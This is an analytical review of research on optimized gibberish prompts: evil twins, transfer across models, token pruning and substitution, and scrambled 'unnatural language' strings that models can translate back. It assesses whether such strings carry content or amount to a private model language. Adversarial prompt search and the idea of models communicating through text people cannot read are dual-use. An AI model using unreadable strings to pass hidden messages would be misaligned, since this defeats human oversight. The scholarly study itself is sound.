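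The twin in the paper's example of transfer to Gemini Pro is much less mysterious. It came from the request "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", and it contains "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI", plus most of a Russian word for "which". A capable model could recover the request from those words much as a person could. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a page by the research group at George Washington University, uses the same twin as its main illustration.

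A useful comparison would test the twins against plain prompts garbled at random to about the same degree. If Gemini Pro did as well on the randomly garbled prompts, the transfer would show only that it can handle damaged text. If it did better on the twins, the optimization would have added something that other models also respond to. The low score on Claude 3 Haiku is ambiguous too, because a model that asks for clarification of a garbled request would fail this test even if it could have worked out what the user wanted.

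The Pythia models allow a cleaner test because they are base models that differ in size but learned from the same data in the same order. Melamed and colleagues took 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and sampled 100 continuations of each from seven Pythia models. They searched for an optimized equivalent of each sentence on each model, then measured its divergence on the other six. They report that prompts optimized on small models transfer poorly to large ones, but prompts optimized on large models transfer extremely well to small ones, sometimes scoring better there than on the original model.

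That asymmetry depends on what the transferred score is compared with. Melamed and colleagues divided it by the twin's score on its original model. But every search found closer twins on the small models. Twins found on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model, while those found on the 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 19.7 on theirs. Dividing instead by the score of twins that the search found on the target model corrects for this.

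| Transfer | Average divergence after transfer | Divided by the score on the original model | Divided by the score of the target's own twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M to 6.9B | 28.5 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| 6.9B to 70M | 18.0 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 160M to 2.8B | 27.1 | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| 2.8B to 160M | 18.4 | 0.88 | 1.29 |

In the corrected comparison, the advantage of transferring from large models to small ones nearly disappears. A transferred twin does somewhat worse than a native one in either direction. So the strings are only partly specific to the model, as one would expect if they combine words that all the models have learned with quirks that only one of them has. The data doesn't support the idea that large models have a richer code that includes the small models' code.

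These Pythia twins are also rather loose equivalents. Even on the model it was optimized on, an average twin makes a typical continuation hundreds of thousands of times less probable than the plain prompt does, and on the larger models hundreds of millions of times less probable.

### Shuffled and missing tokens

In the 2023 version, Melamed and colleagues tested order sensitivity by shuffling the tokens of a plain prompt and of its optimized equivalent, then measuring how far each shuffled prompt diverged from its unshuffled version. For every size of Pythia, the plain prompt was more sensitive in at least 99 of the 100 pairs. In individual shuffles, the plain prompt diverged more about 93% of the time on the smallest model and about 99% of the time on the largest.

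This fits a string whose words contribute their topics but aren't joined by grammar. In Planer and Godfrey-Smith's terms, it suggests that a twin, if made of meaningful parts, is composite and not combinatorial. However, the search procedure alone may have produced this pattern. It replaces one token at a time, so it can't move a word without overwriting another, and the intermediate steps will often make the score worse. The search would therefore rarely find a useful word order even if the model were sensitive to one.

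The result may not hold beyond these models either. Melamed and colleagues contrast it with work by Ishibashi and colleagues on prompts from AutoPrompt, an earlier optimizer. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling those prompts hurt performance more than shuffling hand-written ones did. The effect of shuffling apparently depends on the model, optimizer and task.

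Melamed and colleagues also replaced single tokens with [UNK], a placeholder for an unknown token. In the 2023 version, replacing the last token had the largest effect for both kinds of prompt, while replacing any other token of a twin made relatively little difference. They conjectured that a twin contains a few special tokens that drive the output just by occurring together. But Pythia's tokenizer turns the placeholder into the end-of-sequence marker. After a prompt that ends with this marker, a model is likely to start a new document, so part of the effect probably comes from the placeholder rather than the loss of the original token.

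In the published version, the replacement generally disturbed twins more than plain prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the conjecture about a few special tokens. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues later found in *Evil twins are not that evil* that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output.

The Washington group also removed parts of the model's internal activity. According to GWU, the researchers identified the activation features that differed most between plain and optimized prompts, set them to zero and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens changed. Zeroing these features changed more of them than zeroing random features did, but it didn't consistently affect optimized prompts more than plain ones. So although classifiers can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, these features don't appear to be a separate system for processing optimized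 prompts. This is weak evidence against a special language inside the model, and it is what one would expect if gibberish works through the same associations as ordinary words.

### Why the search doesn't return English

Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute gibberish prompts to searches that ignore how probable the prompt itself is, but this explanation needs qualifying for evil twins. The search for an evil twin tries to match the whole distribution of responses that a plain prompt produces. The plain prompt has a true divergence of zero from that distribution, so no other prompt can match it better, apart from sampling error. A perfect search would therefore find the original prompt, or one with exactly the same effect, even without any preference for English.

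The search returns gibberish because it is imperfect and has no preference for readable text. It stops at a divergence of perhaps 4 or 10, and at that level of fit unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones.

Melamed and colleagues tried to supply the preference with a fluency penalty, which makes the search minimize

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)\;-\;\gamma\log P(p)$$

where $P(p)$ is the probability that the model gives to the prompt as a piece of text and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 1 and found a trade-off between readability and fit. At 0.05, the value they chose, the fit got worse. The strings had fewer special characters but generally remained unreadable, as the penalized star twin shows.

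Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how large the penalty should be. The log-probability of a prompt given $n$ responses is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)+\log P(p)$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the penalized objective with $\gamma=1/n$, which is 0.01 for 100 responses. The chosen value is five times as large, so a prior weighted according to Bayes' rule would do even less to rule out gibberish.

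The star example shows how little a prior would do. GPT-4's question about the creation of new stars fits each response worse than the twin by 11.9 on the logarithmic scale, or about 1,190 over 100 responses, so the prior would have to penalize the twin by more than that. Even if the model gave each token of a ten-token string a probability of one in half a billion, the penalty would be only about 200. By Bayes' rule, the gibberish would still explain the responses far better than GPT-4's question. "What is the star formation process?" explains them better than either, but the search that produced the twin didn't find it.

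The missing prior matters much more when the target is one short answer, as it was in the study by Nando Tezoh and colleagues. Many prompts can make "Roger Federer" probable, and an answer of a few tokens provides too little evidence to outweigh a sensible prior. Adding the prior in their setting should therefore favour readable prompts.

It did, but only with a better search. Instead of looking for the single best prompt, their method draws samples from the distribution of questions given the answer. At each step it proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens in the current question $q$, using a language model to suggest new ones. It accepts the new version $q'$ with probability

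$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(a\mid q')\,P(q')\,Q(q\mid q')}{P(a\mid q)\,P(q)\,Q(q'\mid q)}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the probability of proposing a given change. Changes that make the question and answer jointly more probable tend to go through, while harmful changes get through only occasionally. The process starts from a question written by a copy of the model that the researchers trained to generate text backwards from the answer.

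On the same 371 question-and-answer pairs, the sampler produced the most fluent prompts of the methods tested, but they made the answer slightly less probable than the real question did. An AI judge picked the sampler's question as the most plausible for the answer in 329 cases. However, the judge was instructed to consider naturalness and look out for non-English characters, so it was unlikely to pick gibberish.

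It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the prior. The sampler began with readable text and accepted only about 2% of its proposals. When the researchers gave the penalized gradient search the same kind of start, its fluency improved greatly, nearly matching the sampler's. Both the prior and the starting point seem necessary, since an unpenalized search with a readable start remained much less fluent. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan) also gets coherent prompts from a small number of outputs by using a language model in the search.

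The prior makes the sampled prompts read like questions, but they are often not the original questions. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question asked who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is still about tennis. A question about when Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus became "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?", and the model answered with a date in 1998 instead of the correct year.

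This weakens any inference from a prompt's readability to its content. A prompt that looks like a sensible question may work only because it makes a date likely, just as an unreadable one may work because it contains "Seven", "times" and "fünf". Of these two prompts, the unreadable one more plausibly carries the original request.

Raising the probability of the target answer also doesn't ensure that the model will give it. One string that the unpenalized search found for "Roger Federer" started with "lengULK", and the model answered "Lengulk", apparently copying part of the prompt. A search that scores only one answer doesn't measure what else it has made likely. The evil-twins method scores a hundred varied responses, which leaves much less room for strings that produce irrelevant output.

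### Twins and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a search for evil twins on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The method needs gradients and token probabilities, so outsiders can run it only on models whose parameters are available. *BayesPrompt* appeared in August 2026 but used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024 that the researchers had fine-tuned on questions and answers. The commercial models in the transfer tests are even older.

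Testing the old twins on new models would take few resources and could help distinguish the two main explanations. If the twins work because they contain scraps of human language, newer models should do at least as well with them, since these models are generally better at making sense of damaged text. The twins should work less well on models with different tokenizers and training data if they depend on a code particular to Vicuna and its close relatives. Cold-started twins would make the better test. An experimenter would need to count requests for clarification separately from wrong answers.

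## What the tokens of an optimized prompt do

Optimized prompts often contain words related to their topics, but that alone doesn't show that those words cause the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens of 208 optimized prompts and recorded how the output changed. When they did the same to ordinary English prompts, the output changed in much the same way.

### One continuation as the target

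The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia, about 39 tokens long on average, and let Pythia-6.9B continue each one by always choosing the most probable next token. They left out continuations that closely matched the real article, since the model might have memorized those. For each remaining continuation $t_1,\dots,t_m$, they searched for a string $p$ of ten tokens that minimizes

$$-\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m\mid p)$$

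They kept a string only if Pythia then produced exactly the same continuation, and they stopped any search that hadn't found such a string after 50 rounds.

The search for an evil twin uses a hundred sampled responses, so a good twin has to reproduce much of the model's range of answers. Here a string only has to make the right token the most probable one at each step:

$$t_i=\arg\max_v P(v\mid p,\,t_{<i})$$

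The continuations average 8.4 tokens. A string that gives the right token a 30% chance at each of eight steps may pass as well as one that gives it a 90% chance, even though the first string makes the whole continuation about 6,600 times less probable.

These strings therefore needn't do what the original passages do. One passage introduced a quotation from a reviewer at *Slant Magazine*, and Pythia continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The optimized prompt contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, but it doesn't mention the reviewer or the magazine. It is equivalent to the passage only in that both lead to this sentence. The results also include only strings that produced the continuation exactly, which may favour short and formulaic continuations.

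### Deleting tokens

The researchers tested which tokens were necessary by removing them one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts by an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. Numbers, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the removed tokens but only 24.1% of the kept ones. The kept tokens were more often content words, such as "British" and "King".

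The search can't change the number of tokens, so some of the strangeness of these prompts comes from padding. The amount of padding varies a lot between models. The researchers could shorten 86% of the prompts on Pythia-12B but only 27% on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model they tried, where prompts lost 0.4 tokens on average. Padding is clearly not the main reason optimized prompts are unreadable.

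After pruning, the Pythia-6.9B prompts still have about eight tokens, nearly as many as the continuations they produce. The researchers also report that the search usually failed to find the target with fewer than ten tokens. These lengths give little support to the idea that optimized prompts are a compressed code. The prompts are much shorter than the original passages, but those passages contain plenty that isn't needed to produce the continuation.

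The last token was almost never removable. A language model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position, so it predicts the first token of the continuation from its state at the prompt's final token. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in natural text. One prompt about autoimmune disease ends in "they", and its continuation is "attack the body's own tissues." Another ends in "intuitive", and its continuation is "understanding of the human condition."

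The task explains part of this. The continuations mostly start in the middle of a sentence, so grammar alone rules out most final words for the prompt. A chat model usually receives formatting tokens between the user's last word and its own reply, which may make that word less important.

In their 2025 study of optimized prompts, Melamed and colleagues measured the influence of a token by deleting it and computing how far the model's responses moved:

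$$s_i=d_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{-i})$$

Here $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. The experiments used 17 openly available models and a small one trained for the study on simple children's stories. In both optimized and plain prompts, one token usually had far more influence than the rest. In a plain sentence about a boy called Bob who shows his friends a picture, the final full stop scored 17.8 and the second-highest token, "Bob", scored 1.1. In the corresponding optimized prompt, the final exclamation mark scored 14.0 and the second-highest token, "Timothy", scored 2.6.

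These scores are weak evidence about content. If someone deletes the full stop at the end of a prompt, a base model will finish the sentence instead of starting a new one, so its responses change even if the topic stays the same.

The story model also provides a test of whether optimized prompts are unreadable because tokenizers split words into fragments. Melamed and colleagues gave it a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words, and the search still produced ungrammatical strings. The twin of the sentence about Bob's picture includes "display", "colours", "page", "beamed" and "show", but also "pear" and "mitten". Several of these words are close in meaning to the original, but they don't form a sentence.

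### Keywords and fillers

Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens from the Pile in every position of the pruned prompts. They scored each new continuation against the original with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of their prompts is "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", which Pythia continues with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When "()" replaces "creditors", the continuation becomes "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." The mention of debts evidently came from "creditors", as an English speaker would expect. But replacing "Anne" with "Im" also removes the debts, and the owner sells the painting "to a wealthy collector" instead. So the output depends on combinations of tokens as well as on each token's own associations.

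About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 302.8 and the median only 15, because a few very flexible tokens raise the average. Rakotonirina and colleagues call the flexible tokens fillers and the inflexible ones keywords. The few substitutes for a keyword tend to be related to it in meaning, as when "Irish" replaces "Ireland" or "Iran" replaces "Tehran". The relation is sometimes looser, as when "meeting", "leaving" or "remaining" replaces "forming". The substitutes for a filler are often unrelated to it and to each other.

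Most "filler" tokens can't be replaced as freely as the name suggests. In their examples, the researchers mark a token as flexible if more than 50 replacements, or half a percent of those they tried, leave the continuation unchanged. For a token just over that threshold, more than 99% of replacements still change the continuation. Deleting a filler also changes the output, because the researchers had already removed the tokens that made no difference. Melamed and colleagues describe fillers as tokens with a minimal effect, but that better describes the tokens that pruning removes.

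Some fillers may also matter because of the kind of word they are. The most common members of large substitute sets include numbers and ordinary surnames such as "Moore" and "Smith". Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the model's output may depend on having a number or a name in that position, but not on which one. If they are right, keywords and fillers differ only in degree.

The range of substitutes also helps explain why replacing tokens with [UNK] disturbed evil twins more than plain prompts. That experiment tried only one replacement per position, so a keyword with two possible substitutes and a filler with 300 look equally essential if the placeholder is not among them. The end-of-text marker, which replaces [UNK] in Pythia, is one of the most common substitutes in the large sets. It can therefore be harmless in a filler's position but very disruptive in the last position, so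 the [UNK] experiment is a poor guide to which tokens carry content.

People can partly recognize the important tokens. The four researchers labelled each token as important or unimportant for the continuation. Those labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes. The others had a median of 35 according to the paper's detailed results, or 15 according to its main text. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four researchers agreed 63.3% of the time, whereas four coin flips would all match 12.5% of the time.

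This is some evidence against a private code, since people couldn't pick out the working parts of a code they didn't know. But the labellers were the paper's authors, and they could see the continuation as they worked. Noticing that "creditors" goes with "debts" is much easier than predicting "debts" from the prompt.

### Replacements that change one word

Some replacements change only one word of the output. In a prompt containing "Brown mushrooms", replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changes "the color of the mushroom" in the output to "the color of the face". In another, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Replacing "feather" with "bands" changes "a single bird" to "a single band".

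This is what the parts test requires. Rakotonirina and colleagues take such cases as signs that the prompts are partly compositional, meaning that the effect of the whole comes partly from the meanings of its parts. To check that these weren't lucky examples, they collected every replacement that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, and measured how similar the tokens were in meaning to the old word and to the new one.

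If the prompts were fully compositional, the replacement token would nearly always be closer to the new word than to the old one, as "Toronto" is closer to "Canada" than to "Arizona", and the original token would nearly always be closer to the old word. If the tokens had nothing to do with the changed words, each would be closer to the new word about 50% of the time. The replacement token was closer to the new word in 59% of cases, and the original token was closer to it in 48%.

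The 59% probably reflects a real tendency, since there were many replacements, though they all came from the same 208 prompts. The 48% is hardly different from chance. The similarity scores come from FastText, whose word vectors capture meaning only roughly, so the true tendency could be stronger than these percentages. Even so, the mushroom and Phoenix examples are much clearer than the typical case, and they come from the small minority of replacements that changed only one word.

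They also don't support the idea that the model has its own language, since "Mushrooms", "Phoenix" and "Toronto" do roughly what they do in English. The conditioning reading can explain the examples too, because "Toronto" often appears near "Canada" in Pythia's training data, so Pythia gives one a higher probability after the other. The examples do rule out the claim that every optimized prompt works only as an indivisible whole.

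### Shuffling

The order of the tokens before the last one matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected these tokens to act as unordered keywords, because the last token seemed so important. When they shuffled all the tokens of a prompt, the new continuation had an average BLEU score of 0.03. When they kept the last token in place and shuffled the rest, the score rose only to 0.06.

The researchers suggest that the prompts contain short sequences that belong together, including fragments that jointly spell a word. Some pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, in one order or the other. In 60.5% of those cases, the prompt used the more common order, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

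BLEU falls quickly when the wording changes, so a shuffled prompt could keep its topic and still score close to zero. In one case, a replacement changed "the establishment of a police force" to "the appointment of a police magistrate", which scored only 0.19 and counted as a strong effect. The low scores for shuffled prompts therefore don't show that shuffling destroys the content.

This may also explain why the result seems to conflict with the evil-twins study, in which plain prompts were more sensitive to order than optimized ones. That study used KL divergence, which keeps growing as the responses become less alike. BLEU can't fall below zero, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt once shuffling has left almost none of the original wording in the continuations of either. We don't yet know whether these prompts are composite or combinatorial, in Planer and Godfrey-Smith's sense.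 Finding out would require rating the topics of the shuffled prompts' continuations as well as their wording.

### The same experiments on ordinary English

All of this would be hard to interpret without a comparison, so the researchers repeated the experiments on the original Wikipedia passages.

| Pythia-6.9B | Optimized prompts | English passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before pruning | 10 tokens | 39 tokens |
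| Prompts that pruning can shorten | 73.2% | more than 99.5% |
| Average number of tokens removed | 2.6, among prompts that got shorter | 23.8 |
| BLEU after shuffling all remaining tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On average, 61% of the tokens in an English passage were unnecessary. A passage that ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" still led to "of which would come from the Treasury" after pruning removed "the Government for". Many pruned passages read like telegrams or unstructured lists of words. The last token was again the hardest to remove, and the replacement experiment again revealed both keywords and fillers.

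Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts exploit how language models handle text in general. The model seems to rely heavily on the last token and a few informative words, and it often doesn't need the grammar that joins them. A search that rewards only the output will find strings with those elements, but it doesn't reward making them grammatical.

A 39-token passage can lose a larger share of its tokens than a ten-token string, so the 61% and the rough fifth don't show that English is three times as redundant. But pruning removed at least one of the last ten tokens in 95% of the passages, so the redundancy isn't all in the earlier tokens.

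The control also limits what the deletion and replacement results can show about meaning. An English passage still has meaning even if Pythia produces the same continuation without most of it, so an optimized prompt with unnecessary or replaceable tokens may have meaning too. And if readable English can lose its grammar and keep its effect, the effect of an ungrammatical string is not good evidence that the model has its own language.

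### Different routes through the network

Different internal processes can produce the same output, so the next step is to examine the model's internals. *Unnatural language processing*, the 2023 paper that includes the Antarctica example, concludes that models have "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for such strings.

*Unnatural language processing* tested two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on completing facts such as which continent a place belongs to. It compared phrases written by people, optimized strings of five tokens, and soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors used in place of words. OPT-1.3b answered correctly 28.8% of the time with the human phrases, 46.1% with the optimized strings and 58.0% with the soft prompts.

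The researchers searched for the strings using one set of facts and tested them on another, so the strings had to work for places or people that played no part in the search. That is a modest success in a new context. Some of the strings' advantage over phrases written by people could come from a bias towards common answers, which an optimizer can pick up from its training examples but a person usually won't build into a phrase.

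To compare how the model processed the prompts, the researchers recorded which units in its feed-forward layers each prompt activated. The overlap between two prompts is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for either. The average overlap was between 33% and 66% for prompts of the same kind for the same task, compared with between 13% and 26% for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also distinguish any two kinds from the activity in any single layer, even on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

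Correlations provide stronger evidence that human phrases and optimized strings take different routes through the model. Among human phrases on OPT-1.3b, greater overlap in active units went with more agreement in the answers, with a correlation of 0.60. Between human phrases and optimized strings, the correlation was 0.13, and on OPT-350m it was 0.01. A human phrase and an optimized string can therefore agree on an answer yet share no more active units than a pair that disagrees.

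The evidence is much weaker for the paper's suggestion that only human phrases use a "genuinely linguistic circuit". The researchers looked for units that were often active for one kind of prompt, rarely active for the others, and influential on the output. Only four units in each model qualified for optimized strings. In OPT-350m, those units responded to many computer code terms. In OPT-1.3b, they responded to many ordinary words and word fragments, but seldom to function words or inflected verbs. The researchers say that looser criteria gave similar results.

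An optimized string has hardly any grammar, so it isn't surprising if units that respond to grammatical words stay inactive. The pruned Wikipedia passages, which are telegraphic English, would make a useful control. If they also fail to activate the "linguistic" units, then those units respond to grammar, and their inactivity doesn't show whether the model has picked up the content.

The researchers conjecture that the strings work because activity in these units might nudge the model towards the right area of meaning through connections that arose by accident in training. This is close to the conditioning reading. Training is necessary, since searches on randomly initialized models produced strings that were almost never right. The researchers also suggest that models might communicate with each other more efficiently through unnatural prompts than through English. Their experiments don't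 test this, because an optimizer wrote every string and no model had to write one for another to read. The overlap between human phrases and optimized strings was somewhat higher in the larger of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Rare tokens and states that look different

Melamed and colleagues tested newer models of up to 3 billion parameters. They found that most tokens in optimized prompts are rarer in the training data than those in plain prompts, and they suggest that a model may have had too little training on rare tokens. These tokens could then give a stronger signal during the search.

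A simpler explanation is that a search over the whole vocabulary will often pick rare tokens, even if they have no special effect, because most vocabulary entries are rare and a few words make up most of natural text. Normalized entropy, which is 1 when every token is equally common, was 0.80 for the plain prompts on Pythia-1.4B and 0.93 for the optimized ones. The optimized prompts therefore lie between natural text and a uniform draw from the vocabulary. Testing whether rare tokens have a special role would require a comparison with random replacements.

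The classifiers in the same study could separate optimized from plain prompts using only a few features of the model's internal state. Melamed and colleagues had expected optimized prompts to depend on these features more than plain prompts would, but the results of setting these features to zero contradicted this. The features are therefore more useful for identifying optimized prompts than for explaining how they work.

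The comparison across layers is also hard to interpret. In early layers, the provisional predictions for the two kinds of prompt are similar in instruction-tuned models but not in base models, perhaps because of how the prompts are formatted. The measurements come from the last token, and in the usual chat format every prompt ends with the same formatting tokens. Little information from other tokens has reached the last one in early layers, so the predictions there would be similar whatever the user had written. Prompts for base models have no such formatting, so the early predictions reflect whichever token ends the prompt.

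If this explanation is right, the early similarity is not evidence of shared content. The late convergence isn't either, because the researchers had discarded the prompts whose output differed too much, leaving only 624 of 1,200 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The separation in the middle layers is therefore the most informative result, and it would help to know whether two English paraphrases of the same request separate by as much.

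### Processed differently and not understood

A difference in internal states alone doesn't show that a model understands plain English but not an optimized prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost never leave a language model in exactly the same state at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that did. Even adding a comma to a sentence changes the state, so if every difference in state meant a difference in understanding, a model could never understand two sentences in the same way.

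The evidence on optimized prompts also shows that the differences are systematic, since a classifier can learn them from one set of prompts and recognize them in another. The relevant comparison is therefore between two kinds of ordinary prompt that both make sense but differ systematically.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models tasks such as naming a country's capital, either through a written instruction or through worked examples like "Japan, Tokyo". For each method, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the right answer. The two methods shared only 7 of the 20 heads on Llama-3.2-3B and 4 on Llama-3.1-8B.

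Few people would say that the model understands the instruction but not the examples, or the reverse, so it can evidently grasp the same task by different routes. This greatly weakens the argument that optimized prompts have no content because the model handles them differently, though it doesn't show that they have content.

### Swapping internal states

Classifiers and layer-by-layer predictions show what information is present in a state, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the state and see what happens.

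Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this for words in different languages, using a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, and copied an internal state from the first run into the second:

$$h_i^{(j)}(T)=h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the state at token $i$ after layer $j$. In one experiment, the source prompt asked for the Italian equivalent of the German word for "book", while the target prompt asked for the Chinese equivalent of the French word for "lemon". From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers replaced the states at the French word with those from the end of the German word. When the replacement began at an early enough layer, Llama 2 7B produced the Chinese word for "book".

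The model could thus use information from the German word in a different language pair. Averaging the states for "book" over several source languages improved the translations, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the concept. The model could also write a definition from the averaged states.

A similar experiment could largely settle what a model takes from an optimized prompt. Someone could write a target prompt that asks for a French translation of an unrelated request, then replace that request's states with states from the gibberish about stars. If the model wrote a French request to describe how stars form, it would have extracted content that works in a task the search never optimized for. The same procedure with "Describe the star formation process" would show how well the transfer works for plain English.

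Swapping states between the two prompts in their original setting would prove much less. Both prompts lead to descriptions of star formation, so the output would stay about the same whether the states contained the request or only the beginning of the answer. This is a particular problem in the late layers, where the states mostly reflect the next words of the output.

The experiment would also need a control prompt that produces the right output but has different content from the original. *BayesPrompt* offers a candidate, a question about an episode of *Friends* that its search substituted for a question about American football because both call for a date. States from the *Friends* question shouldn't yield a translation about football. If they did, the method would be picking up something other than the content of the prompt.

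No published study appears to have run this test on optimized prompts. Melamed and colleagues zeroed features, which is also a causal experiment, but it can only show that the model depends on a feature, not what the feature means. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) uses the same technique as this test, replacing the final token's state under one prompt with the state that another prompt produces and leaving the rest of the first prompt's context in place.

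A successful transfer would be strong evidence that an optimized prompt has content for the model, though it wouldn't show whose language the content is in. A failure would be harder to interpret. Dumas and colleagues moved simple concepts that the model could store at the end of a single word. The request about stars may be spread over many tokens, and the gibberish tokens don't line up with the tokens of the plain version. An experimenter could easily copy the wrong states and mistakenly conclude that the gibberish has no content.

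The five-token strings for completing facts would probably be easier to test, because each one works with hundreds of different subjects. Davidson and colleagues averaged the outputs of the most important attention heads over many examples of a task and summed them into a single vector. When they inserted the vector from written instructions into a run without instructions, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The same could be done with the string about continents. If its vector made a model name the continent of a place in a run without the string, the string would have given the model a reusable version of the task, and not just a push towards "Antarctica".

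## Scrambled strings that models can translate back

Swapping internal states would show whether a nonsensical string gives a model something it can use in a new task. A simpler test is to put the string into an ordinary prompt for a different task and mark the answers. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. Their results are the strongest evidence so far for the view that such strings are messages in a model's own language. They call strings "unnatural languages" if they look incomprehensible to people but keep their meaning for language models.

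The title echoes a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that image classifiers can be fooled because they rely on real patterns that people can't see. Duan and colleagues make a similar claim about text, so it matters whether people can see the patterns in their strings.

### Searching for a string to translate

The search starts from a plain sentence $S$ and looks for a string that makes several models likely to output $S$ when asked to restore it:

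$$S'=\arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models and $t$ over reconstruction tasks, such as an instruction to translate the string into natural language. Duan and colleagues used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. The search is a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient that draws candidates from both models. The models split text into tokens differently, so the search converts each candidate back to text before scoring it on both. It starts with the words of $S$ in random order, with a few exclamation marks added.

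For "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week", the search found a string nearly three times as long as the sentence. The middle reads "stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch", and "GoldMine" appears near the end. A patient reader could probably work out that GoldMine's stock price did something last week involving 20%, but no word in the string clearly means "increased". If models could distinguish this string from one found for a 20% fall, the string would contain information that people miss. Duan and colleagues don't report any such pairs, and a model might just guess that the price rose.

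Another example is a word problem about Carly, who collects seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14. Its optimized version contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all the numbers, mixed with unrelated text such as "algebra dinner!" and "WriteStatus". To get the total of 49 arms, a model has to assign five arms to each of the seven starfish and 14 to the seastar. The string's word order is misleading, since "14" stands directly before "starfish" and the nearest number to "seastar" is 7. But a model has surely learned that starfish usually have five arms, so it could pair the numbers correctly without help from the string.

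This search has the same form as the one Rakotonirina and colleagues used to make Pythia produce a fixed continuation, except that the instruction to translate now stands between the string and the target. A high score therefore shows that the string makes the model output $S$ after that instruction, which is compatible with either reading. How the model responds to the string when given a different instruction is more interesting.

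### Questions that the search never used

Duan and colleagues gave models the strings as background, then asked about them in plain English. One dataset, SynContextQA, has 100 short facts that GPT-3.5 made up about nonexistent companies and people, so a model couldn't answer from memory. One fact is that a company called EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. Each fact generally has two questions, about what happened and who did it. The other, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy word problems like the one about starfish, where the answer takes a few steps and doesn't appear in the text.

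As a baseline, the models also got the starting point of each search, which is the original words in random order with exclamation marks.

| Model | Plain: facts | Plain: problems | Shuffled: facts | Shuffled: problems | Optimized: facts | Optimized: problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (used in the search) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
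| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

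The five models not used in the search kept 82% of their plain-text accuracy on the facts and about 61% on the problems. These results are hard to explain if a string only raises the probability of one target output, as one version of the conditioning reading holds, because the correct answers were not the target and the search did not use the questions.

However, the shuffled words account for much of this. Without any optimization, they gave the same five models 55% of their plain-text accuracy on the facts and 31% on the problems. The questions also help, since one like "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?" repeats almost the whole fact. The string only has to supply a name, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right keyword. The word problems are a better test because a model has to combine several numbers correctly.

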